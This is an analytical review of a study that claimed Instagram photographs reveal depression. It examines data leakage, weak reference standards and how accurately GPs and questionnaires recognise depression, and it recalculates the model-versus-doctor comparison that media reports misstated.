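| Feature | Depressed, before diagnosis | Depressed, after diagnosis (calculated) | Controls |
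|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.360 | 0.328 | 0.338 |
| Saturation | 0.348 | 0.327 | 0.347 |
| Brightness | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.547 |
| Likes | 12.7 | 20.1 | 18.9 |

Before diagnosis, depressed participants' photographs were bluer than the controls' and had almost exactly the same saturation. After diagnosis, they were greyer and less blue than the controls'. Only the difference in brightness held in both periods. Lower saturation did predict depression in the Pre-diagnosis regression, but only after adjustment for the other features, so "greyer" does not describe the pre-diagnosis photographs themselves.

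The change in saturation fits Reece and Danforth's worry that people start to portray their depression once they have a diagnosis. It could equally be an effect of treatment or of time. Time is a serious alternative explanation for the whole Pre-diagnosis comparison, because the depressed participants' photographs stop at diagnosis, while the controls' continue into 2016. In 90% of cases the diagnosis came between 2013 and 2015. Phone cameras and fashions in filters changed over those years, and people gained followers. Depressed participants received fewer likes than the controls before diagnosis and more after it, which also suggests an effect of time. The Pre-diagnosis model may therefore have been partly separating older photographs from newer ones.

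Reece and Danforth argue that the Pre-diagnosis results are probably a lower bound on what the method can do, because that model had considerably less data. But it had 25% fewer user-days, which seems too small a reduction to matter much. Any help from the age of the photographs, or from recognising individuals, would have made the model's accuracy look better than it was.

### The same people in training and test data

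*Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* reports that all the classifiers were trained on "a randomly-selected 70% of total observations". The observations are user-days, and neither version of the study mentions keeping each person's days together. If the days were split at random, almost every participant had some in the training set and some in the remaining 30%. Someone with only ten user-days would have a 97% chance of this, and the average participant had 149.

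Reece and Danforth knew about data leakage. They trained a separate Pre-diagnosis model because testing the All-data model on photographs it had already learned from would have inflated its accuracy. This prevents the same photograph from appearing in both the training and test data, but different photographs from the same person could still appear in both. The paper's wording leaves a little doubt about how they split the data, which the analysis code they posted on GitHub could settle.

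Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain why this matters with an example of four people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. Two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to who is ill in this group, and a program tested on people it has never encountered would be right about half the time. If each person supplies ten recordings, and the program is trained on nine and tested on the tenth, it can match the speed to the person and copy that person's label. It would then be 100% accurate on these four people but still useless for diagnosing a fifth.

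Saeb and colleagues also measured the effect on real data, using a random forest to identify what 30 people were doing from their phones' motion sensors. The error rate was about 2% when they divided the recordings at random. When they kept each person's recordings together, it was 27% with two people and between 7% and 9% with all 30. They also simulated patients and healthy people, and tried the trained programs on ten new simulated people. Keeping each person's data together gave a much closer estimate of the true error, which random division badly underestimated. Almost half of the studies in their review of health prediction from phones and wearable sensors had used random division. They classed a study this way if its authors wrote that they had randomly split the whole dataset, and the Instagram study meets that criterion.

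Little and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, raised another possible explanation for a gap between the two kinds of test. The model may do worse in the person-by-person test because it is underfitted, meaning too crude to capture a pattern that varies from person to person. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) examined this with voice and finger-tapping recordings from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. Underfitting alone did not explain the gap. Voice recordings gave better accuracy than tapping recordings under random division, but a random forest could not detect the disease from voice in the person-by-person test.

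The same paper proposes a test for this problem that would suit the Instagram data well. Researchers shuffle the labels among people, so that each person has the same label on all their days but the labels are no longer related to illness. They then rerun the analysis, dividing the data at random, and any accuracy above chance must come from recognising people.

Nobody has published how much this leak helped the Instagram models. Nine features as crude as average brightness and number of likes can't identify people reliably, and if they could, the models would have been right far more than 60% of the time. But the models did only slightly better than guessing, so even weak recognition of individuals could account for their whole advantage. Likes probably help with that recognition, since an account with many followers gets many likes on most of its photographs. Very active users make the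 leak worse. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, a large study with negative results, found that this kind of leak is particularly damaging when some people contribute many records, and it limited the number of records per person to reduce the resulting bias.

Random division also makes the results look more certain than they are. Reece and Danforth report a standard deviation of 0.008 for the All-data model's recall, but this measures only how much recall changed when they divided the same user-days differently. If they had tested the model on people rather than user-days, counting each of the 71 depressed participants once, a recall of 70% would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

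Guntuku and colleagues objected that the study counted days although it had measured depression only once per person. Dividing the data properly would not answer this objection, because it concerns the labels. Reece and Danforth took the user-day from De Choudhury and colleagues' earlier research on social media posts. But the user-day only helps if a person's label can change from one day to the next, and in Reece and Danforth's study it could not.

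### Faces

Reece and Danforth report that depressed participants were more likely to post photographs with faces, but that their photographs had fewer faces on average. They suggest that depressed people may spend time in smaller groups. In the 2016 version they also suggested, but had not tested, that many of these photographs might be self-portraits, which they called the "sad selfie" hypothesis.

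In the raw averages, the depressed group had slightly more faces per photograph than the controls, 0.631 compared with 0.623, which doesn't quite match the reported finding of fewer faces. The depressed group had fewer only in the regression, which in effect compares days with the same number of face photographs. Roughly 41% of the depressed group's photographs and 37% of the controls' had at least one detected face, so the depressed group's face photographs must have contained fewer faces on average.

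The face-detection software was also unreliable. Reece and Danforth checked 400 photographs by eye and found that the software was right nearly 80% of the time when it detected no face, but only about 60% of the time when it detected one. It undercounted faces in the controls' photographs by an average of 0.2 per photograph, and hardly at all in the depressed group's. That difference in error is many times larger than the difference between the groups' face counts. It may be due to chance, because the check was small and the errors varied widely, but the study is still weak evidence about who depressed people spend time with.

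### What human raters saw

To find out whether people notice the same features that the software measured, Reece and Danforth asked other Mechanical Turk workers to rate 13,184 of the photographs. Each worker saw 20 at random and scored them from 0 to 5 for how happy, sad, likable and interesting they seemed. The raters didn't know that the photographs came from Instagram or that the study was about depression. At least three people rated each photograph, and Reece and Danforth averaged their scores.

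Photographs from depressed participants seemed a little less happy (2.30 compared with 2.51) and sadder (0.84 compared with 0.76). In a regression with all four ratings, only happiness and sadness predicted which group a photograph came from. The standardised difference in happiness is about 0.20, larger than for any colour feature in either dataset. This suggests that the ratings were not weaker predictors than the computed features, although the abstract describes them that way. The comparison is rough, because the raters saw only some of the photographs. For the depressed group these came from around the time of diagnosis, and for the controls they were the most recent 100.

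The ratings had almost no relationship to colour. Sadness had a correlation of −0.02 with hue, −0.07 with saturation and −0.04 with brightness, so people did not find the bluer or darker photographs sadder. People rated photographs with more faces as happier, and this was the clearest link between the ratings and the software's measurements, with a correlation of 0.25.

Reece and Danforth infer that the software detects something that people's impressions miss. That is possible, but the raters did not agree closely with one another, though they call the agreement good. Two people's sadness scores for the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.19, and their happiness scores 0.39. At that level, even the average of three sadness ratings would be mostly noise, which would weaken its correlation with any other measure. It is just as likely that the colour differences are too small, or too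 dependent on a few people, to mean anything about mood.

### The authors' cautions and the study's reputation

Reece and Danforth warn that "depression" covers a range of conditions that often occur alongside others, and that one kind might account for their results. All of their depressed participants had received a diagnosis. People who seek help tend to be well informed, feel little stigma and have support, so the findings may not apply to people who never see a doctor. The absence of the 43% who refused to share their data is another source of bias, though the pair mention the refusals mainly as a sign of public distrust. They also expect models of this kind to become less accurate as social media habits change, and describe their findings as "promising leads" rather than "enduring facts".

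They were even franker in interviews. Reece told Thompson that this was "preliminary work", which other researchers needed to test and replicate before anyone could safely claim that an algorithm identifies depression on Instagram. Danforth described it as "not yet a diagnostic test, not by a long shot" in a statement quoted by Oldt (2017). In WTOP's *Can Instagram Photos Suggest Who Might Have Depression?* (2017), the psychiatrist John Torous called the participants essentially "professional test takers" and asked whether they reflected the general population. Danforth agreed that nobody knew whether the method worked for typical users.

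The study was among the 20 most widely discussed academic papers of 2017, but later accounts have not always included these cautions. *Social Media for Mental Health*, a 2025 review, cites it as showing that healthy and depressed users' photographs are easy to tell apart. It also reverses the finding on hue, attributing the higher values to healthy people. Weak testing also remains common in this field. Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media* describes a review in which roughly 17% of the studies had not properly divided their data into training, validation and test sets.

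## How well general practitioners recognise depression unaided

Reece and Danforth took their figures for general practitioners (GPs) from a meta-analysis by Mitchell, Vaze and Rao (2009), *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care*. On average, the GPs identified half of their depressed patients and wrongly diagnosed depression in about one in five of the others. These figures are mostly based on brief opinions about patients who had come for any reason, so they probably understate how well a GP can recognise depression over several visits.

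### The 2009 meta-analysis

Mitchell, Vaze and Rao found 118 studies of how accurately GPs diagnose depression unaided. They analysed only the 41 that used a structured or semi-structured interview as the reference standard, which covered 50,371 patients. Of these, 22 measured only how often GPs identified depression in patients who had it, and 19 also measured how often GPs correctly ruled it out. In those 19 studies, GPs on average identified 50.1% of patients with depression (sensitivity; 95% confidence interval 41.3% to 59.0%) and correctly ruled it out in 81.3% of patients without it (specificity; 74.5% to 87.3%).

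The base rate of depression was 21.9%, which is high for general practice. At that rate, Mitchell, Vaze and Rao put the positive predictive value at 42.0%, meaning that more than half of the patients whom GPs diagnosed with depression did not have it according to the interview. They put the negative predictive value at 85.8%, so GPs were right about roughly six in seven of the patients they judged not depressed.

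Mitchell, Vaze and Rao also describe what this means for 100 patients, of whom roughly 20 are depressed. The GP identifies ten of the 20 and misses ten. Of the other 80, the GP wrongly diagnoses 15 and clears 65, so wrong diagnoses outnumber missed cases.

False alarms are even more common at lower base rates. In *Depression may be overdiagnosed in primary care*, Bland (2009) recalculated the figures for a practice where 10% of patients are depressed. Among 100 patients, the GP would miss five and wrongly diagnose about 17, so fewer than one in four diagnoses of depression would be correct. Bland, a GP, concluded that unaided diagnoses of depression are "usually wrong". This is fair for positive diagnoses at either base rate, but GPs are usually right when they decide that someone is not depressed.

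Across 41 studies in the meta-analysis, GPs correctly identified depression in an average of 47.3% of cases. The figure was 52.6% in the 29 prospective studies and, as Bland explains, 33.6% in the 12 studies in which researchers searched patients' notes afterwards. Notes are often incomplete, so a missing diagnosis does not prove that the GP failed to notice the depression. *A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis* (2025) repeats the 47.3% and 33.6% side by side, which makes it seem that GPs wrote down only some of the diagnoses they had made, although the second figure comes only from the 12 studies of notes.

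GPs diagnosed 50.1% of depressed patients, and 42.0% of their depression diagnoses were correct. *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*, a study that adapted Reece and Danforth's methods, mistakenly gives 42.0% as the share of depressed patients whom GPs diagnosed.

### What these studies ask of a doctor

GPs normally decide for themselves when to consider depression, but researchers need their opinion on every patient, including those who have come about a sore knee. In a large English study, reported in *Dimensional perspective on the recognition of depressive symptoms in primary care* (Thompson, Ostler and colleagues, 2001), researchers gave a questionnaire to everyone aged 16 or over in the waiting rooms of 55 practices in Hampshire. The GP then saw each patient as usual and, without knowing the questionnaire score, rated them on a four-point scale from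 no depression to moderate or severe depression. GPs had only one nine-minute consultation and whatever they already knew about the patient to go on. Many patients bring several vague complaints to an appointment, and GPs rarely deal with mental health separately from the rest.

Asking GPs about depression may also change their answers, because the question can prompt them to recall signs they would otherwise have ignored. Carey, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of general practitioner unassisted detection of depression*, tried to reduce this effect in a study of 51 Australian GPs. They put depression on a one-page checklist with smoking, obesity, alcohol and overdue screening tests. The GPs could consult their notes and fill in the checklists at the end of a session.

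Carey and colleagues point out that a GP can disagree with the reference standard without having made a mistake. Some patients see one doctor about their mental health and another about everything else, and may not mention their low mood to the second. GPs may use the word "depression" for bereavement or for low mood caused by a physical illness, although neither necessarily meets the criteria for major depression. They may still describe a patient as depressed after treatment has worked, which a study would count as a false alarm even though the GP knows the patient's history.

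### Other estimates

A meta-analysis published a year earlier, which covered non-psychiatric doctors in general, found a lower sensitivity of 36.4% and a specificity of 83.7%. Sensitivity varied significantly with how the researchers had documented the doctors' diagnoses, so studies that relied on notes may explain part of the difference. The GPs studied by Thompson and colleagues had an average sensitivity of 36.1% and a specificity of 91.5% when judged against a questionnaire score. These GPs were more reluctant to diagnose depression, so they missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms.

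Carey and colleagues' results seem to match the 2009 meta-analysis almost exactly, with a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 87%. But their reference standard was a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9, which 20% of their patients reached. Many of those patients probably did not have major depression. Carey and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of 88% for the PHQ-9 at this cut-off. If that is right, the share of patients with major depression, *p*, follows from the share who scored 10 or more:

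0.88 × *p* + 0.12 × (1 − *p*) = 0.20, so *p* = 0.105

Only 46% of the high scorers (0.88 × 0.105 / 0.20) would then have had major depression. A GP who agreed perfectly with a diagnostic interview would therefore have had a "sensitivity" of 46% in this study, lower than that of the actual GPs. So the study shows that GPs and the PHQ-9 often disagree about who is depressed, but it can't show which of them is right.

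Averages also hide large differences between doctors. In the Hampshire study, one GP rated none of 95 patients as depressed, while another rated 28 of 73 as depressed. Of the 49 Australian GPs whose results Carey and colleagues could analyse, 11 had a sensitivity of 30% or less and 15 had a sensitivity of 70% or more. Each GP had only about six patients with a high score, so some of this spread must be due to chance.

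A 2011 meta-analysis of 25 studies from five wealthy countries found average sensitivities ranging from 46% in the United Kingdom to 64% in Italy, but the confidence intervals were too wide for the difference to be significant. Individual Dutch studies ranged from 26% to 79%. Dutch GPs were significantly better than American and Australian GPs at identifying cases while raising few false alarms. However, Carey and colleagues note that three of the four Australian studies included only older patients, so the comparison may not be fair to Australian GPs.

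Detection appears to be much lower in poorer countries. *Under detection of depression in primary care settings* (Fekadu, Demissie and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 country-level reports from low- and middle-income countries. In four of them, clinicians identified no depressed patients. Across the four reports that used a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as the standard for depression, the pooled detection rate was 7.0%. Questionnaire scores are a weak standard here too, and some of the clinicians were nurses or auxiliary health workers. But false positives on the questionnaire could explain a rate this low on their own only if hardly any of the high scorers were depressed.

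GP records can also miss most cases of depression in a wealthy country. *Assessing and predicting adolescent and early adulthood common mental disorders* linked the GP records of 3,084 young people in south-west England to an assessment at age 17 or 18 that classified 243 of them as depressed. Researchers found between 3.7% and 24.3% of these cases in the records, depending on whether they counted only treated diagnoses or also included symptoms and prescriptions. These figures don't measure GPs' skill, because the sample came from the general population and some of the young people may never have mentioned their symptoms to a GP.

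### Mild cases and later diagnoses

GPs recognise severe depression more often than mild depression. In the Hampshire study, Thompson and colleagues used the Hospital Anxiety and Depression scale, a questionnaire that gives a depression score from 0 to 21. A score of 8 or more indicates possible depression, and they treated 11 or more as probable depression. The table shows how many patients the GPs missed at different cut-offs.

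| Depression score | Patients | Share whom GPs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 3,668 | 65% |
| 11 or more | 1,307 | 50% |
| 13 or more | 661 | 41% |
| 15 or more | 295 | 31% |
| 18 or more | 64 | 20% |

Nearly three quarters of the missed patients scored between 8 and 10, so it is doubtful whether they had depression. Thompson and colleagues argue that earlier studies therefore made GPs look worse than they are. Many mild cases get better without treatment, and there was little evidence at the time that treating them helped.

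Thompson and colleagues also calculate that GPs missed one probable case in every 28.6 consultations. That rate is low partly because most patients aren't depressed. A GP who never diagnosed depression would have missed one in about every 14 consultations.

Severity explains many of the missed cases but far from all. GPs still missed half of the patients with probable depression and nearly a third of those who scored 15 or more. However, they rated 76% of the patients with probable depression as having at least some emotional disturbance, so in about half of the missed cases they had noticed distress but judged it fell short of an illness.

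GPs can also correct a missed diagnosis later. Mitchell, Vaze and Rao found that GPs were more accurate in studies that followed patients for 3 to 12 months than in those that relied on a single assessment or on notes. Researchers had criticised single-visit studies for overlooking later diagnoses, so Kessler, Bennewith and colleagues followed up patients in general practice (*Detection of depression and anxiety in primary care*, 2002). According to Bland, 22 of the 54 patients whose GP had initially missed their condition received a diagnosis during follow-up. If GPs later diagnosed the same share of the ten missed patients in Mitchell, Vaze and Rao's example, sensitivity would rise from 50% to about 70%.

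That estimate is optimistic. Kessler and colleagues' study was small and covered anxiety as well as depression, and some patients may have become more ill before their GP made the diagnosis. A late diagnosis also leaves patients untreated for months, and the episode may be over by the time it is made. But it is reasonable to conclude that a sensitivity of 50% better reflects how often GPs recognise depression in a single visit than how often they recognise it over a year.

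Thompson and colleagues warn that if GPs diagnosed depression more readily, there would be more false alarms and probably more unnecessary treatment. If 20 in every 100 patients are depressed, raising sensitivity by ten percentage points finds two more of them, while losing ten points of specificity adds eight false alarms. Training doesn't reliably avoid this trade-off. In the trial that included the Hampshire study, giving GPs a clinical guideline and teaching about depression had no detectable effect on how often they recognised it.

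### What a short questionnaire adds

Henkel, Mergl and colleagues (2003), in *Identifying depression in primary care*, tested GPs and questionnaires on the same patients, so the two can be compared more fairly than across separate studies. The reference standard was the CIDI, a fully structured interview, and 17% of the patients were depressed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Labelled depressed, per 100 patients | Of these, depressed |
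|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided GP | 65% | 74% | 33 | 11 |
| Brief PHQ | 78% | 85% | 25 | 13 |
| WHO-5 | 93% | 64% | 46 | 16 |

Out of every 100 patients, the Brief PHQ, a version of the Patient Health Questionnaire, correctly identified two more as depressed than the GPs did and wrongly labelled ten fewer. The WHO-5, a five-question measure of well-being, identified nearly everyone who was depressed, but it labelled almost half of all patients as depressed. In a published response, Fahey, MacGillivray and Sullivan argued that the WHO-5 was no better than a GP, because only about a third of the patients labelled by either were depressed. They were right that a positive result was about equally reliable from either, but the WHO-5 missed fewer depressed patients, one in every 100 patients compared with the GPs' six.

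Another reader objected to the CIDI as a standard, citing a study in which it detected only half of the people whom a clinical interview identified as currently depressed. GPs and questionnaires were both judged against the CIDI, so its errors do not automatically favour either. They may have helped the questionnaires, however, which, like the CIDI, ask fixed questions about symptoms.

The best current estimates of the PHQ-9's accuracy come from meta-analyses of individual participants' data. The protocol for *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)* explains that combining published results can exaggerate accuracy, because researchers often report only the cut-offs that worked best in their own sample. With the original data, researchers can apply the same cut-off to every study. Using the same cut-off matters because most of these studies are small. In the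 100 studies examined in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, the median study included 28 people with major depression, and the "best" cut-off ranged from 3 to 18.

Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled data from 44,503 people in 100 studies. Compared with semi-structured interviews, a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 85% (95% confidence interval 79% to 89%) and a specificity of 85% (82% to 87%). Specificity was similar whatever the reference standard, but sensitivity was lower against the MINI, and a median of 21 percentage points lower against other fully structured interviews. The 85% sensitivity therefore depends on treating the semi-structured interview as the best standard.

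A practice can start with the even shorter PHQ-2, which consists of the first two questions of the PHQ-9, on low mood and loss of interest. In their meta-analysis of studies in primary care, Mitchell and colleagues estimated its sensitivity at 89% and its specificity at 76%. Levis, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 alone and in combination with the PHQ-9*, tested a two-step procedure in which only people who score 2 or more on the PHQ-2 complete the full questionnaire. This procedure was about as sensitive as the PHQ-9 alone and slightly more specific (87% compared with 85%), and 57% fewer people had to answer all nine questions.

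The next table applies these averages to 100 patients, 20 of whom are depressed.

| | Depressed patients found | Depressed patients missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided GP | 10 | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| PHQ-2 | 18 | 2 | 19 | 48% |
| PHQ-9 | 17 | 3 | 12 | 59% |

The three rows come from different studies, so the comparison is only approximate. The PHQ-9 also has an advantage because it asks about the same nine symptoms as the interviewer. Still, it detects more depressed patients than an unaided GP and gives fewer false positives, and the comparison within the same patients also favours it. But two in five people with a positive PHQ-9 in this example are not depressed, rising to three in five at a base rate of 10%.

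### Why national bodies disagree about screening

As Negeri and colleagues note, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening for depression, but the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care and the UK National Screening Committee do not. In England, NICE's 2009 guideline advised against screening everyone. According to National Elf Service's *Whooley questions have high sensitivity and modest specificity*, the guideline recommended two short questions for patients at higher risk, such as those with a long-term physical illness.

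The disagreement seems to be more about whether screening benefits patients than about how accurate the questionnaires are. Supporters of screening argue that depression is treatable and that GPs miss many people who have it. Carey and colleagues add that untreated depression harms people's work and relationships and increases the cost of their medical care.

But screening is meant to find depression that nobody has yet recognised, which is less common than depression was in most of the studies above. If 5% of the people screened have unrecognised depression, a PHQ-9 as accurate as Negeri and colleagues report will be positive for 185 of every 1,000, and about 143 of those 185 will not have depression. Someone has to assess all 185, which takes time from other patients, and some people without depression may be given treatment they don't need.

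A positive result also doesn't help if the doctor doesn't act on it. Several readers who responded to Henkel and colleagues cited a 2001 systematic review by Gilbody, House and Sheldon. It found that GPs who received all their patients' questionnaire scores did not recognise more mental disorders. In two studies, GPs who received only the high scores recognised more depression but did not treat more of it. The review found no evidence that patients' health improved. It is 25 years old and predates nearly all research on the PHQ-9, so it can't establish whether the same is true of current practice.

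In 2002, the American task force endorsed screening only in practices with systems to ensure accurate diagnosis, effective treatment and follow-up (Nease, 2003). By 2023 it was recommending screening for all adults. A country's decision on screening may therefore depend partly on how much treatment it can offer. It may also depend on which trials it accepts as evidence, because a trial that combines screening with better treatment cannot show how much the screening contributed.

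A questionnaire is a more demanding benchmark for a new tool than an unaided GP, even where practices don't screen routinely, because any practice could start using one immediately. Patients can complete it in the waiting room. In Carey and colleagues' study, an entire touch-screen survey that included the PHQ-9 and questions about other health risks took 12 minutes on average. A tool that analyses photographs, voices or medical records could beat the unaided GP's 50% sensitivity and 81% specificity and still be less accurate than the PHQ-9.

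A less accurate tool might still be useful if it reached people who never see a doctor, or if it provided information that a questionnaire does not. To show that it adds information, researchers would have to test the questionnaire with and without the tool in the same patients, and compare both results against a diagnostic interview. They would then need a trial to find out whether the extra diagnoses improved patients' health, which national bodies also want to know about questionnaires.

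## Does the model beat the doctor? A like-for-like calculation

In August 2017, news reports said the Instagram model detected depression 70% of the time, compared with 42% for doctors. These percentages measure different things. When we calculate the same measures for both at the same base rate, the doctors do better on nearly all of them. But the studies behind the figures differ too much to show whether the model or the doctors would do better with the same people.

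### Where the two percentages came from

The 70% is the All-data model's sensitivity, the share of depressed participants' user-days that it labelled as depressed (69.7% before rounding). The 42% is the general practitioners' positive predictive value, the share of their depression diagnoses that were correct. The doctors' sensitivity was 50.1%, and the model's positive predictive value was 60.4%. A headline comparing sensitivities would therefore have given 70% for the model and 50% for the doctors.

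The confusion began with Reece and Danforth (2017), who wrote that GPs "only diagnosed depressed patients correctly 42% of the time", which most readers would take to mean that GPs missed the other 58%. Their table correctly lists the 42% as precision and gives recall separately as 0.510. *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care*, the source of the doctors' figures, gives recall as 50.1%, so someone probably swapped two digits. With the correct recall, the doctors' F1 score would be 0.457 instead of the 0.461 in the table. Neither difference matters to the comparison.

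Reece and Danforth also wrote, more misleadingly, that GPs were "more likely than not to misdiagnose healthy subjects as depressed". GPs misdiagnosed about 19% of the patients who weren't depressed. More than half of GPs' diagnoses of depression were wrong, but that is a different error rate. The quoted description does fit the All-data model, which labelled 52% of the controls' user-days as depressed.

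### How the comparison spread

The University of Vermont's press release for the study, *When You're Blue, So Are Your Instagram Photos*, described the computer's 70% "detection rate" as more reliable than doctors' 42% "success rate". Purtill (2017) made the mistake explicit in *This algorithm can spot depression by studying your Instagram posts*, writing that doctors accurately identified depressed people only 42% of the time. Jenkins (2017) used the same two numbers in *The Way You Use Instagram Can Show if You're Depressed*.

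Other outlets stretched the claim further. IFLScience's *Feeling Blue Social Media Colors Diagnose Depression More Accurately Than Doctors* attributed the 70% to diagnosis from a single image. Gifford's *Instagram Can Diagnose Depression "Better Than Doctors"* reported, in effect, that the algorithm was 28% more effective, apparently after subtracting one percentage from the other. Quartz's headline, *Instagram posts can reveal depression better than anything patients tell their doctors*, describes a comparison that nobody made. Fierce Healthcare quoted a tweet by cardiologist Eric Topol that summed up the result as "better than humans".

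Volunteers only rated the photographs for qualities such as how happy or sad they seemed. The press release also reported, incorrectly, that the volunteers had tried to tell depressed people's posts from healthy people's and had done worse than the computer.

GetDoc's *Software used to screen social media photos for depression signs* criticised the media for ignoring the study's limitations and pointed out that the doctors had worked without questionnaires. Yet it repeated the main error, describing the 42% as the share of depressed people whom GPs diagnose. It also put the model's false alarms at 24%, which understates how often the model flags people without depression. The 24% is a share of all user-days, including those of depressed people, who cannot produce a false alarm.

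The fairest early report was KQED's 2016 *Depressed?*, which compared the Pre-diagnosis model's precision, 54%, with doctors' precision, 42%. Reece called this "a 25 percent improvement over those human rates". But a higher base rate raises precision even if the test is no better, and 38% of the user-days in the model's dataset came from depressed people, whereas 21.9% of the doctors' patients were depressed.

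### The same measures at the same base rate

Sensitivity and specificity don't depend mathematically on the base rate, so it is possible to work out what the models' precision would be among the doctors' patients. Neither study contains this calculation. For the All-data model at a base rate of 21.9%:

positive predictive value = (0.697 × 0.219) / (0.697 × 0.219 + 0.522 × 0.781) = 0.153 / 0.560 = 27%

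The table gives the results for 100 patients, about 22 of whom are depressed.

| At a base rate of 21.9% | All-data model | Pre-diagnosis model | Unaided GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 32% | 50% |
| Specificity | 48% | 83% | 81% |
| Depressed patients found | 15 | 7 | 11 |
| Depressed patients missed | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| False alarms | 41 | 13 | 15 |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 35% | 42% |
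| Negative predictive value | 85% | 81% | 86% |
| F1 score | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Youden's index | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The doctors' two predictive values are the published ones. The formula gives 43% and 85% instead, because averages pooled from many studies aren't exactly consistent with each other.

Reece and Danforth reported that the All-data model improved on doctors' accuracy "on most metrics", meaning recall, precision and F1 score. At the doctors' base rate, it beats them only on recall. The Pre-diagnosis model still has slightly higher specificity than the doctors, but its precision, reported as 25% better than theirs, becomes about 17% worse.

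The All-data model does find four more depressed patients than the GP, at the cost of 26 more false alarms. Someone who thought a missed case far worse than a false alarm might accept that. But a GP could make the same trade without any photographs. Suppose the GP diagnosed depression as usual, and then also labelled 41% of the remaining patients as depressed by drawing lots. The false-alarm rate would be:

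0.187 + 0.41 × 0.813 = 0.52

and the sensitivity would be:

0.501 + 0.41 × 0.499 = 0.71

This matches the model's false-alarm rate and slightly exceeds its sensitivity of 0.70. So the model's one advantage over doctors, its higher sensitivity, is no greater than doctors would gain by diagnosing extra patients at random. To match the Pre-diagnosis model's false-alarm rate of 17%, a GP could withdraw one diagnosis in nine at random and would still find 45% of depressed patients, compared with the model's 32%.

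Doctors have a higher positive predictive value than the model at every base rate. At the full Instagram dataset's base rate of 53.5%, the doctors' value would be 76% and the model's 60%. At the pre-diagnosis dataset's 38%, the values would be 62% and 54%. This is because a positive diagnosis from a GP multiplies the odds that the patient is depressed by about 2.7 (0.501 / 0.187), while a positive label multiplies them by 1.3 if it comes from the All-data model and 1.9 if it comes from the Pre-diagnosis model.

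The F1 score is an exception. At a prevalence of 53.5%, the All-data model's F1 is 0.65 and the doctors' would be 0.60, but labelling every day depressed would give 0.70.

Uncertainty about the doctors' figures matters more. At the lower ends of both 95% confidence intervals in *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care*, GPs would have a sensitivity of 41.3%, a specificity of 74.5% and a Youden's index of 0.16, about the same as the models'. At the upper ends, the index would be 0.46. Both extremes are unlikely, because doctors who diagnose depression more readily tend to have higher sensitivity but lower specificity. The less favourable meta-analysis of non-psychiatric doctors, with a sensitivity of 36.4% and a specificity of 83.7%, gives an index of 0.20 and a positive predictive value of 39% at the same base rate. Doctors still do better than the models on both measures, but only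 slightly on Youden's index.

### In the general population

A tool that analyses social media would be most useful outside GP surgeries, where depression is less common. *HDGNN-Mamba2*, a study of brain scans, cites a World Health Organization estimate that about 332 million people have depression, or roughly 4% of the world's population. The next table applies that 4% rate to 1,000 people. The column for doctors is hypothetical, because GPs don't assess people who never come to see them.

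| At a base rate of 4% | All-data model | Pre-diagnosis model | Unaided GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed people found, of 40 | 28 | 13 | 20 |
| False alarms | 501 | 160 | 180 |
| Positive predictive value | 5% | 7% | 10% |

The All-data model would label more than half of the population as depressed, and about 19 in 20 of those labels would be wrong. The Pre-diagnosis model is more relevant for finding people whom no doctor has diagnosed. It would miss two thirds of them and raise 12 or 13 false alarms for each one it found.

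A higher estimate of depression's prevalence doesn't change the results much. *Fusing Visual, Textual and Connectivity Clues for Studying Mental Health* (2019) reports that depression affects 6.7% of Americans each year. At that rate, the positive predictive values would be 9%, 12% and 16%.

### What arithmetic cannot repair

The recalculation assumes that the models would keep their sensitivity and specificity in general practice patients, which is doubtful. The Instagram study compared people who had high symptom scores with people who reported no history of depression. Many general practice patients fit neither description, such as people who are grieving or whose depression ended years ago.

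Models that analyse video have trouble when the setting changes. *Context Matters* (2026) tested a deep neural network and an older technique for detecting depression from visual features, using recordings of mothers with their children and of patients with clinicians. Neither method generalised well from one setting to the other, possibly because depression does not look the same in a structured interview as it does in play with a child. Moving from Instagram users to a GP's patients could be a bigger change, since both settings in the study involved people on camera.

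The two studies also used different reference standards. The GP study used interviews, while the model study used a reported past diagnosis plus a questionnaire score. Requiring a past diagnosis complicates the comparison with doctors, because it excluded anyone whose depression doctors had never recognised. Every participant in the depressed group reported that a clinician had already diagnosed them, so by this measure doctors had eventually identified all of them.

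A weak reference standard can also count a model's correct answers as errors. In *DepressLLM* (2025), a study of a language model that looks for depression in personal narratives, two psychiatrists reviewed cases where the model disagreed with the PHQ-9. They often found the model's answer appropriate, and in one case suspected that the person had misreported their symptoms. However, they did not always agree with each other, and they criticised the model for treating past troubles as current ones. They were also commenting on the model's answers and keywords, which could have swayed them, so an independent interview would have been a better check.

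The comparison may understate the model's accuracy, because the doctors' figures count patients while the model's count user-days. Diagnosing a person would require a rule for combining the labels from many days. Suppose everyone posted on 100 days, and the rule classified a person as depressed if the All-data model labelled at least 61 of those days depressed. If each person's days were independent, the rule would correctly identify about 98% of depressed people and clear about 95% of the others, far better than GPs do. If the model gave a person the same label every day, the rule would identify 70% and clear 48%, the same as the model's figures for single days.

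The first result is not realistic, because one person's photographs resemble one another. Someone who likes dark pictures will keep posting them, so adding more days won't correct a mistaken prediction. The published figures aren't enough to work out how much pooling days would improve accuracy. They are also probably inflated, because the model could recognise people whose other photographs were in its training data, and pooling days could make this worse.

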